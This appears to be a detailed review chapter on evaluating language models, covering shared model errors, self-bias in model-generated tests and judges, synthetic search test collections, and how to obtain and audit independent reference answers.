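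A more basic objection is that models may fail together because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. (Garg is also an author of the earlier study.) But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, so a mistake that every model makes looks like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between those models vanished, but it came back as they added models from other companies. They conclude that we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

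*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating difficulty from people. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, on items that 100 people had also labelled. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 22 points lower than independent voting would have given, and difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of this shortfall. Models therefore seem to share mistakes for reasons other than difficulty, although the majority label is itself questionable on items that divide people.

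A model that repeats a mistake in the answer key gets the same credit whether the question was hard or the two models learned the same falsehood. The reason for the shared mistake matters more when choosing a remedy, because a differently trained model might avoid the falsehood but would probably also struggle with a hard question.

The evidence on change over time is weaker. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models to pick the most important sentences in 120 web documents. After subtracting the overlap expected from the sentences' position and length, agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Two human readers agreed at 0.040. The task had no right answer, so this shows convergence in choices, not in errors. Models can also converge by improving. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*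 (2026), newer models from different providers agreed more closely on a ratio calculated from transcripts, partly because they calculated it more correctly, but their results still correlated at only 0.61.

Testers considering using another model's answers can look for shared errors before they have a trustworthy key. Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, both have accepted a false one. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared errors without any human labels. The count misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they would if they firmly held the same mistaken belief.

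## Generating test questions with a model and measuring its advantage on them

Using only tests written by people would keep a model's mistakes out of the answer key, but such tests have their own problems, most obviously cost. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, describe BenchMaker, which uses a language model to write a multiple-choice question in about 23 seconds for half a US cent. In search evaluation, people have to judge whether each passage that a system retrieves answers the query. The Deep Learning Track, a yearly search evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), never had human judgments for more than 82 queries in a year. Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SynDL*, used GPT-4 to judge passages for 1,988 queries.

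A test also stops being useful once most strong models get nearly everything right, because their scores are then too close to distinguish them. Evaluators call this saturation, and Xu and colleagues observe that models now saturate new tests within months.

For some purposes, no suitable test exists. Researchers have little material for testing translation from languages such as Bemba, spoken in Zambia, or Aymara, spoken in the Andes, and public coding tests don't cover companies' private code. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build tests from code changes that Meta engineers had already made.

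Finally, published tests leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. Developers train models on web text that includes the questions from well-known tests, and often the answers, so a model may get a question right because it has seen it before. In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) asked six models whether a given version of a software package satisfies a rule such as "at least 2.0 and below 3". The models got 93% to 99% right on questions from public, official test suites and 70% to 90% on new questions written by language models. Chen and Liu had asked the models writing the questions to make them difficult, so memory explains only part of the gap, and perhaps a small part. Newly generated questions avoid contamination until someone publishes them, unless the generator reproduces a question it remembers from training.

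### From a description to a finished question

BenchMaker needs only a description of what to test. For the shop's chatbot, that might be "answering customers' questions about returns". It then works roughly as follows:

1. The generator lists attributes on which questions can differ, with several values for each, such as the product (shoes, coats, lamps) and the problem (wrong size, damage, late delivery). The software picks a combination for each question. Without this, a model asked for two hundred questions tends to write the same few over and over.
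2. The generator writes the question, then its reasoning, then the answer options, and finally the label that marks the right option. It checks each part as it goes and starts again if it finds an error.
3. The generator answers its own finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the label, it compares the two lines of reasoning and decides which one to keep.
4. The software uses the share of those attempts that disagreed with the label as a measure of difficulty. It shows the generator some of the hardest questions so far and asks for a harder one.
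5. The software filters out questions that repeat others in the same batch.

The same model writes, checks and answers, so the checks catch slips but not mistaken beliefs, such as the 60-day returns period.

Measuring a question's difficulty by how often the generator disagrees with its own label works much better than asking the generator to aim for a given level. On general-knowledge questions, the rate of disagreement had a correlation of 0.42 with how often other models failed, while the level requested in the prompt had a correlation of only 0.02. But a generator can disagree with its own label because the question is hard or because the label is wrong, so a procedure that keeps asking for more questions like those with high disagreement may collect faulty ones.

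Faulty questions make tests look harder than they are. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had several models write 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and filtered out about 11% as faulty or impossible to grade. Models that wrote more faulty questions also tended to write surviving questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62). A model's skill at answering questions only modestly predicted its skill at writing them.

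Across 12 models, scores on BenchMaker's generated test had a correlation of 0.967 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. That is an excellent result by the usual check, but the check can easily miss an advantage for the model that generated the questions, because raising one model's score hardly changes a correlation over twelve.

### How much a model gains on its own test

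In *SILENCER*, Yuan and colleagues measured this bonus directly. Generated tests vary in difficulty, so a raw score of 80% on one and 70% on another means little. They therefore divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's score ÷ average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-made test

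Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on a human-made test, where the reference models also average 50%. Its relative scores, which are its scores divided by the reference averages, are 1.10 and 1.00. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each generated tests with BenchMaker and then took all seven sets. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average model scores 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 corresponds to about six percentage points, enough to change the order of closely matched models.

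The human-made tests in this comparison, MATH and MMLU-Pro, are public, and some of the models had apparently been trained on them. A statistical check found signs of contamination in two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. Those models did well on the human-made test, so by comparison they looked unusually weak on nearly every generated one, including their own.

This makes the figures for individual models unreliable, but it doesn't affect the averages. The seven models were also the reference models, so their relative scores on any one test must average 1. If contamination raises some relative scores on MATH, it lowers the others by the same total. The average of 0.103 therefore depends only on the generated tests. It means the models scored, on average, about 10% above the group's average on the tests they had written themselves.

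To find where the advantage came from, Yuan and colleagues started with the human-made test and had the model do one part of the work at a time.

| Source of the advantage | What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | Questions, which o3-mini then reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
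| Style | New wording for human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Whole self-bias | Questions and answers | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong answers account for 67% of the sum of the effect's three parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The parts add up to more than the whole effect (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so they must overlap or partly offset each other. Still, a model clearly gains mostly by repeating its own mistakes, and much less from familiar topics or wording.

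The second row is the least certain. Measuring it required people to reword and answer thousands of questions, but Yuan and colleagues used o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, instead. Two of the seven generators were also OpenAI models, so some mistakes they shared with o3-mini may have counted as correct. The row for wrong answers doesn't have this problem because its questions and official answers came from the human-made tests.

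### When the wrong answers are gone

If wrong answers cause most of the advantage, the advantage should shrink when the answers come from another source. Chen and Liu's test of software versions lets us check this. They asked Claude, GPT and Gemini for difficult questions, discarded the suggested answers, and had two independently written programs work out the right ones. They kept a question only if the programs agreed.

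Five of the six models did better on questions from their own family than on questions from the other two, by 3 to 10 percentage points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The sixth, Gemini, did 14 points worse on its own family's questions, and that difference was significant. Each family contributed only 60 questions, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage of five points, and the results are as consistent with a small advantage as with none.

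Comparisons like this also don't separate a model's advantage on its own questions from the difficulty of those questions. The relative scores in *SILENCER* were designed to separate the two. In Zheng and colleagues' computer science test, six of eight model families scored higher on their own questions, by 0.2 to 2.6 points, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower and Qwen 3.1 points lower.

Their data on the full panel of 12 models help explain these exceptions. Among questions that software could grade, the panel scored about four points lower on Qwen's than on the others. Qwen therefore did slightly better on its own questions than their difficulty would suggest. The panel scored about three points lower on Claude's questions, which explains only a third of Claude's shortfall.

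The generators' advantage in this test was small even though they wrote the answers as well as the questions. Zheng and colleagues had a separate model look for wrong answers and ambiguous questions, then dropped the items it flagged. This probably removed some of the mistakes that would have helped a generator.

### Mixing several generators

*SILENCER* also proposes remedies. Three of them repair individual questions, one for each source of the advantage:

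- To broaden the choice of questions, every generator sees the attribute lists that all the generators produced and merges them into a better one.
- To vary the style, a randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
- To correct wrong answers, the original generator sees how all the others answered, with their reasoning, and then decides on the label again.

The last remedy mixes questions from all the generators into one test. The software starts with equal shares from each generator and calculates how each model does on the mixture. It then gives a larger share to generators whose own tests produce results similar to the mixture's, and repeats both steps until the shares settle.

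The table gives the results in mathematics. The starting figure is slightly higher than 0.103 because this experiment used a larger pool of reference models.

| Version of the test | Average self-bias | Correlation with the human-made test |
|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With the three repairs | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| With repairs and an equal mixture | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| With repairs and a weighted mixture | 0.014 | 0.939 |

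Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full procedure cut the average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens, the units of text developers charge for when people use their models.

Mixing questions from several generators accounted for most of the reduction in the advantage, and much of its effect is dilution. In an equal mixture from three generators, each model wrote only a third of the questions it answers, so an advantage of 0.100 should shrink to about 0.033. The measured figure was 0.031. With seven generators, dilution alone would leave 0.014, and the measured figure was 0.008. Lengthening the test from 50 to 200 questions per topic did not reduce the bias of an equal mixture, which stayed at 0.021.

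According to o3-mini, which again stood in for human annotators, repairing the answers raised the share of correct labels only from 87.7% to 89.2% and made Gemini's labels slightly worse. About one answer in nine was therefore still wrong in the repaired tests. In a mixture, no single model gains much from these mistakes, but they still lower the scores of more accurate models, and mixing would not remove mistakes that all the generators share.

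In language understanding, with MMLU-Pro again as the human-made test, *SILENCER* found an average starting correlation of only 0.68 for BenchMaker's tests, compared with the 0.967 reported in the earlier paper. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because *SILENCER* used different models and 50 questions per topic instead of 500. But a tester who generates a short test with whichever model is at hand should probably expect a correlation closer to 0.68.

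Mixing questions from several models may also be unfair to models that wrote none. If a shop compares chatbots built on models A, B and C, and only A and B write questions, C gets no bonus. In *SILENCER*, nine of the 16 possible reference models weren't generators, and the generators' advantage over the reference models was still close to zero, so the disadvantage to models that wrote no questions was probably small. Another risk is that a generator much better than the rest might produce a test that ranks models differently and more accurately, and the weighting procedure would give that generator a smaller share because its ranking disagreed with the others.

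*MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, used a simpler version of the idea, with questions written by GPT, Gemini and Qwen models. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 35.5% of the questions from its own family, and 36.7% and 36.0% of those from the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 43.7% of the questions from its own family, and 42.2% and 43.3% of the others. These differences are so small that it hardly matters which model wrote a question.

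### When the model writes the test and grades it

In translation, which has no single right answer, testers often have a model write the source texts and then grade the translations without a reference. Xu and colleagues examined what happens when one model writes the texts, translates them, and grades the translations.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts for each pair of languages. To keep the texts varied, the prompt specified a topic, style and length for each one. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the text graded each translation from 1 to 6. The researchers then converted the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 for the best translation.

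The table gives the average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, a language of Kenya and Tanzania.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each of the three models came first on its own test. One of them may be the best translator, but at least two of these rankings must have the wrong winner. A company that asked a single model to set and mark the test would have chosen that model.

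Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the other two models. A negative number means the model favours itself, the reverse of the convention in *SILENCER*. Claude gave itself a rank of 1.12, while the others gave it 1.56 and 1.78, so its self-bias is 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55.

They also isolated the effect of writing the texts by grading the translations with MetricX-QE, a program unrelated to the three models. They isolated the effect of grading by using texts written by people.

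| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Graded translations of human-written texts | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Wrote the texts and graded | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound. All three models showed significantly more bias when they both wrote the texts and graded the translations than when they only wrote the texts. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves slightly more when they only graded translations of human-written texts than when they did both jobs. This comparison is rough because the texts differ, but doing both jobs looks clearly worse than grading alone only for Claude.

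#### Why the texts favour their writer

The models' texts were less varied than the prompt was meant to produce. Xu and colleagues compared the texts by counting the short sequences of letters they shared. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even when they were about different topics. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's also got stuck repeating a phrase. One of Gemini's texts, about mobile phones, repeated the Aymara word *lurawinak* dozens of times. Gemini's own translation left out the repetition and ended the sentence sensibly.

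This self-repair gave Gemini a small advantage. In Aymara, 90% of Gemini's translations of its own faulty texts kept the repetition, compared with 94% of the other models' translations. GPT-4.1 had no such advantage on its own faulty Aymara texts, but it produced too few of them for a firm conclusion.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers selected 50 of the 200 texts in each set. With the 50 most similar texts, the bias from writing the texts was −0.24 for Gemini, −0.30 for GPT-4.1 and −0.21 for Claude. With the 50 least similar, it was −0.17, −0.20 and +0.05. Picking varied texts is an easy way to reduce this part of the bias. When the models also did the grading, picking varied texts helped Gemini more but Claude and GPT-4.1 less, and the improvement for GPT-4.1 was too small to distinguish from chance.

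The bias also depends on the language. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, none consistently favoured itself, presumably because all three write varied English. A second experiment, which used general chatbot questions instead of translation, had more mixed results. Gemini's self-bias was −0.02 in English and −0.39 in Bemba, while GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both.

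Asking for a reference translation along with each text made the texts easier. The MetricX-QE error score for Bemba, where lower is better, fell from 8.5 to 2.7 for Gemini, from 5.3 to 4.8 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.1 to 3.9 for Claude. Gemini in particular seems to have avoided sentences it couldn't translate. But without the references, when the models wrote only the Bemba texts, they still favoured themselves, by −0.52, −0.25 and −0.76.

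#### Other models as the measure of truth

This design treats the other two models' opinion as the truth, but that opinion is biased too. Suppose three models translate equally well, so that a fair judge would give each an average rank of 2, and every model puts itself first. Each model then gets an average rank of 2.5 from the other two. Its measured self-bias is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, although it has moved itself up by only one place. The published figures may exaggerate the bias in the same way. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would be a better standard, but these are hardest to get for the languages where people most need generated tests.

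A model's bias matters less when it isn't one of the models being tested. The same three models also tested three weaker, freely downloadable models on Bemba, and all produced the same ranking: Gemma 3, then Mistral Large, then Qwen3. The results differed only in how far behind Qwen3 was. A team choosing between small models can reasonably use a test from a much stronger model, provided that none of the candidates was trained on the stronger model's outputs.

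### Search tests, where the ranking holds and the scores don't

Search researchers have compared generated tests with a better standard, the judgments of expert assessors employed by NIST. A search test consists of documents, queries, and judgments of how relevant each document is to each query. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) added generated queries to the 2023 Deep Learning Track, so that the same systems answered both real and generated queries.

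They picked 1,000 passages at random and had GPT-4 filter out those that made no sense on their own. GPT-4 and T5, a smaller model, then wrote queries that the remaining passages would answer. NIST's assessors looked at 97 of these queries and kept 31, rejecting any that seemed unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages. The result depends a good deal on this human selection. Even so, the generated queries didn't look much like what people type: GPT-4's averaged 10.7 words, while real ones averaged 5.8.

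The 31 systems ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of query. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and 0 if they do so for only half the pairs. With human judgments throughout, tau was 0.815, so about 43 of the 465 pairs were ordered differently. When GPT-4 also judged the passages for the generated queries, tau was 0.857, even though GPT-4 and the assessors often disagreed about individual passages.

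One shortcut was to count only the passage the model had used to write the query as relevant. Tau then dropped to 0.157, little better than a random order. The assessors had found more than 70 relevant passages for the average generated query, so this rule penalised systems for finding good answers in other passages. A tester makes the same mistake by generating a question from one page of a shop's website and accepting only that page as a correct search result.

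The 2024 paper reported little sign that the generated test favoured systems built on GPT-4 or T5. *SynDL* reported the same with a much larger set of GPT-4 judgments. However, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) reported a bias after reanalysing the 2023 data with a statistical model that separates the effects of the judge, the query and the type of system.

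Most of the increase came from GPT-4's more generous grading overall. They estimated that replacing the human assessors with GPT-4 raised scores by 0.207 on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards systems for putting the most relevant passages first. This estimate is for a traditional search system, with the other factors at their baseline. On MAP, a stricter measure of how early all the relevant passages appear, the increase was 0.069. GPT-based systems gained a further 0.032 on MAP, but their further gain of 0.018 on NDCG was not statistically significant. Systems combining GPT with T5 lost slightly on MAP. GPT-4's queries were also easier than real ones, which raised scores further.

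These findings are compatible with a good ranking. Suppose three systems deserve scores of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and the judge scores each one 0.20 too high. The scores become 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, which are far too high but still in the right order. If the judge adds another 0.02 for systems built on its own model, only pairs less than 0.02 apart can change places. Among 31 systems of very different quality, few pairs are that close, so tau stays high.

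But the close pairs often matter most. In *SynDL*, the two best systems of 2023 scored 0.906 and 0.901 on NDCG, and the third scored 0.885. A bonus of 0.02 for one of them could decide which came first but would barely change tau.

Coding tests show the same pattern. In Shahidi and colleagues' work, graders from two model families ranked the coding agents identically, but one gave scores about 11.5 points higher. The researchers also tested a deliberately bad grader that read only an agent's own account of its work, not the code. Its average scores still put models of known strength in the expected order, but it passed 96% of the top model's attempts, while the proper grader passed 73%. A team using the bad grader only to find the best model would have noticed no problem, but if it required a 90% pass rate before using a model, it would have approved one that fell well short.

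Agreement between rankings can also depend on how systems are scored. In *GenTREC*, Türkmen, Kutlu and colleagues (2025) used a model to generate 96,196 documents for $126. They asked it to make about 19,000 relevant to a particular search topic and the rest irrelevant, and assumed that it had done so. Of the documents meant to be relevant, 83% were. Scoring systems by the share of relevant documents in their first 100 results gave a ranking that almost perfectly matched those from two older human-judged tests. The rankings were very different when only the first ten results counted, which is closer to what most people look at.

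## Getting reference answers that do not depend on the tested model

Wrong reference answers were the main reason that models scored too well on tests they had generated, so a tester gains most by getting the answers from another source. Mixing several generators reduces each model's advantage but leaves most of the wrong answers in the answer key. Reference answers can come from experts, existing records, later events, calculations or formal proofs, or from a person who corrects a model's draft.

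### Experts

Experts can answer almost any kind of question, including those that need judgment, such as whether a worn sole counts as a defect. This is cheap for the shop, whose returns staff could answer a hundred customer questions in an afternoon. Specialist questions cost much more. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of very hard academic questions, usually called HLE. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 public questions, attracted partly by $500,000 in prizes, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium. The prize money comes to $200 per public question, which excludes the reviewers' time and the work on thousands of rejected questions.

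Experts also make mistakes and disagree with one another. Some will ask a language model for help, and if they ask the tested model, the answer key again depends on that model, even though the answers are credited to a person. Asking experts to give a source for each answer makes this easier to catch.

### Existing records and later events

Sometimes the answer already exists, such as the refund on a particular order in a shop's records, and a program can copy it into the answer key with almost no effort. This method suits questions of fact, but it fails when the record is wrong, out of date or badly copied.

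*JFinBench* (2026) uses professional exams in the same way. It is a Japanese finance test built from the latest certification exams, and its makers can update it as new exams appear. In one accountancy exam question, the candidate has to pick the correct pair of statements about company audits. Exam boards have already done the hard work of writing such questions, and a new exam is unlikely to be in the training data of existing models. At first, the software that copied the questions treated lists of conditions inside them as answer options, and it left the words "continued on the next page" in questions that ran over a page. Human reviewers caught both errors.

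The answer to a forecasting question doesn't exist when the question is asked, so no model can have seen it in training. For example, a tester might ask on Monday whether a parcel will arrive by Friday. The tester has to wait to learn the answer. Until then, the tester can store only the rule for settling the question. That rule needs careful wording, because people may disagree about whether a parcel left with a neighbour has arrived.

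### Calculation by a program

For questions with a calculable answer, the tester can write a template, which is a question with gaps for the numbers:

*A customer buys* n *pairs of shoes at* p *dollars each, with* d *percent off, and returns* r *pairs within 30 days. How much should the shop refund?*

A program picks the numbers, puts them into the question and stores the result of this formula as the reference answer:

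refund = r × p × (1 − d/100)

If the customer buys three pairs at $40 each with 25% off and returns two, the refund is 2 × 40 × 0.75 = $60. If the program picks five pairs at $60 each with 10% off and four returns, the refund is 4 × 60 × 0.9 = $216. Once the template exists, generating ten thousand more questions takes almost no extra work, and the tested model has no influence on the answers. The program needs a rule that the number of pairs returned can't exceed the number bought, or it will eventually generate a question in which a customer buys three pairs and returns four.

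A mistake in a template affects every question made from it, whereas an expert's slip affects only one answer. Suppose the 25% discount applies only to orders of three or more pairs, and the shop takes it back when a return brings the order below three. A formula that omits this rule gives the wrong answer for every such order. If the tested model wrote the formula, the answer key contains the model's own misunderstanding of the policy. Using two independently written programs, as Chen and Liu did for software versions, catches many of these mistakes, though both programmers may misread the policy in the same way. Templates also produce narrow tests. Changing the numbers prevents a model from reusing memorised answers, but a model that has practised this type of sum will still find every question easy.

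A program can also check the result of a task that has many correct solutions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from a company that tests AI models independently, describes AutomationBench-AA, in which models carry out 657 office tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and other business software. No model judge is involved. A program examines the final state of the software for objectives, which the model had to achieve, and guardrails, which it must not break. Breaking any guardrail gives a score of zero for the task, and otherwise the score is the share of objectives achieved. For the shop, an objective might be a $60 refund on the right order, and a guardrail that all other orders stay unchanged. (Tests for computer code work on a similar principle.)

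### Formal proofs

In mathematics, the tester can ask for a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the rules. Any valid proof passes, including one the tester never thought of, whichever model wrote it.

The weak point is the translation of the question into a formal statement. If the translator forgets to require that a number is positive, the formal statement may be false, or much easier to prove than the intended one, and the checker cannot detect the mistake. Someone who understands the mathematics should therefore read the statement, especially if the tested model translated it. Few people have the skills to do this, and formal checking only works for problems that people can state formally, which excludes most questions that customers ask a shop.

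### A model's draft that a person corrects

An expert can usually correct an answer more quickly than write one. For questions from live use, Langfuse's *Golden dataset evaluation* recommends having a domain expert correct the application's own reply, which is typically the first draft of the expected output.

The answer's independence then depends on how carefully the expert checks the draft. A reviewer with the returns policy open will change "60 days" to "30 days", but one who reads only for tone will approve the draft. To measure this, the tester can hide the drafts for a random part of the set and have reviewers answer those questions from the source. Suppose their answers differ from 10% of the hidden drafts, but they change only 2% of the visible ones. Then about 8% of the visible drafts probably contain mistakes that the reviewers missed.

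Corrected drafts also keep most of the model's wording. If the grader compares wording as well as content, this gives the model an advantage even when every fact is right.

### A generator that knows more than the tested model

A generator can get an independent answer by copying it from a document or tool result that the tested model doesn't receive. AutoBencher, a research system for generating benchmarks, does this with sources such as Wikipedia articles, and DeepEval's Synthesizer tool does it with a company's own files. This method costs far less than paying experts to write answers, and it suits any subject with good documents.

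The arrangement works if the answer really comes from the document, the document is right, and the tested model has to manage without it. The generator can still fail in several ways:

- It may ignore the document and answer from memory, giving 60 days when the policy says 30.
- It may see only an extract. "30 days" is a correct reading of section 2 of the policy, but wrong for sale items if section 5 gives them 14 days.
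- It may write a question that makes sense only next to the document, such as "How long does the customer have?"
- It may misuse a tool, for example by counting cancelled orders in a database query about sales.

A tester can require the generator to quote the passage that supports each answer, then use a program to check that the passage appears in the document. This catches invented quotations but not misreadings of real passages.

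A chatbot that searches the shop's documents before replying will often find the same policy that the generator used, so the generator has no information that the chatbot lacks. If both models misread section 5 in the same way, the chatbot gets credit for a wrong answer. In such applications, a person should check the reference answers that depend on difficult passages.

Such a check doesn't always cover whether the underlying facts are true. *MisleadQA* (2026) tests whether misleading text leads models to answer wrongly, using pairs of texts that support a correct answer and a false one. Two annotators examined each of 150 items and passed 149. This is good evidence that the texts fitted the intended design, but it provides no evidence that the source facts were true, because the annotators assumed they were.

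### How often human-made keys are wrong

Tests written by people have wrong answers too. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) audited MMLU, one of the best-known of these tests, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Fourteen experts re-examined 100 random questions from each subject. They checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option was the one in the answer key. Where possible, they traced the question to its original source.

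"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, counting unclear questions as well as wrong keys. The errors are concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key. Many of the errors seem to come from careless copying, such as splitting one option into two.

The faulty questions made the models seem to know less than they did. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, and between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. Their ranking changed too, and Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first. But there were only 43 sound questions, and the best and worst models were about three questions apart, so chance probably explains much of the new ranking.

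#### The disputes over Humanity's Last Exam

The way HLE's organisers chose its questions probably raised its error rate. They accepted only questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong key passes that filter because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempted submissions, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If 5% of the submissions had wrong keys, and no model's answer matched a wrong key, those 3,500 would have made up 27% of the questions sent to expert review. Reviewers didn't have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

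In July 2025, the website AI World reported on an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools. Using its own AI agent and human experts, FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions it examined. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key gave oganesson, but scientists have made only a few atoms of it, and it may not be a gas.

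Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many objections it takes to call an answer wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

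In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because settling them would need specialist knowledge or unstated assumptions. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. The last two columns of the table cover only questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer.

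| Model | Original HLE | Corrected HLE | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The overall order stayed the same, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from seven points to five. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first among these four models.

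The rise of 30 to 40 points on those questions may be somewhat too large, because leading models helped identify suspicious items and propose repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but to the extent that they deferred to the models, the corrected key is biased toward answers that models tend to give.

By late 2026, evaluators had moved from the original Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to a refined version, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists the original as a legacy test and HLE-Diamond as its replacement. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, split equally between reasoning and knowledge.

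### What a 5% error rate does to two strong models

Suppose 5% of the reference answers in a test are wrong. A model's score is then:

score = 0.95 × (accuracy on sound questions) + 0.05 × (share of wrong keys that it matches)

Model A gets 96% of the sound questions right, and model B gets 95%.

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound questions only | 96% | 95% | 1 point |
| Whole test, if neither matches any wrong key | 91.2% | 90.25% | 0.95 points |
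| Whole test, if A matches 10% of the wrong keys and B matches 40% | 91.7% | 92.25% | −0.55 points |

If neither model matches the wrong keys, the gap hardly changes. B scores above A once its rate of matching the wrong keys exceeds A's by more than 19 percentage points, because 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095, which cancels A's lead of 0.95 points. This could happen if B had memorised a published test along with its errors. Gema and colleagues suspect memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones.

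The wrong keys also make a strong model's failures misleading. In the second row, A loses 5 points because of the key and 3.8 because of its own mistakes, so a developer who studies A's failures to see what needs improving will mostly be reading correct answers. A perfect model would score 95% on this test, so a score of 97% should worry the tester.

### Why deleting the disagreements makes the test worse

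If testers clean an answer key by deleting every question where a model's answer differs from the key, they remove many of the faulty questions, but also every sound question the model gets wrong.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, 50 have wrong keys. The tested model correctly answers 760 of the 950 items with correct keys and matches 10 of the wrong keys. A better model correctly answers 855 of the 950, including 720 of those 760, and matches none of the wrong keys. The table shows what happens if the tester uses the tested model as the filter, assuming it gives the same answers again.

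| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 770 |
| Wrong keys | 50 (5%) | 10 (1.3%) |
| Score of the model used as the filter | 77% | 100% |
| Score of the better model | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Filtering made the answer key more accurate, but the test now ranks the two models in the wrong order. The tester removed 40 faulty items along with 190 sound ones, all of which the weaker model had failed. The weaker model gives the same wrong answers as the ten faulty keys that remain. Filtering with a third model would avoid favoring the weaker model directly, but the tested model would then get no credit for answering questions that the third model couldn't.

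Disagreement is much more useful for choosing which questions a person should check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used 73 multiple-choice questions from existing exams. It flagged every question that no model or only one model got right, then checked those by hand against the original exam materials. The check led to corrections of two wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were hard, needed an image or referred to another question, so deleting every flagged question would have removed some of the hardest valid ones in the test.

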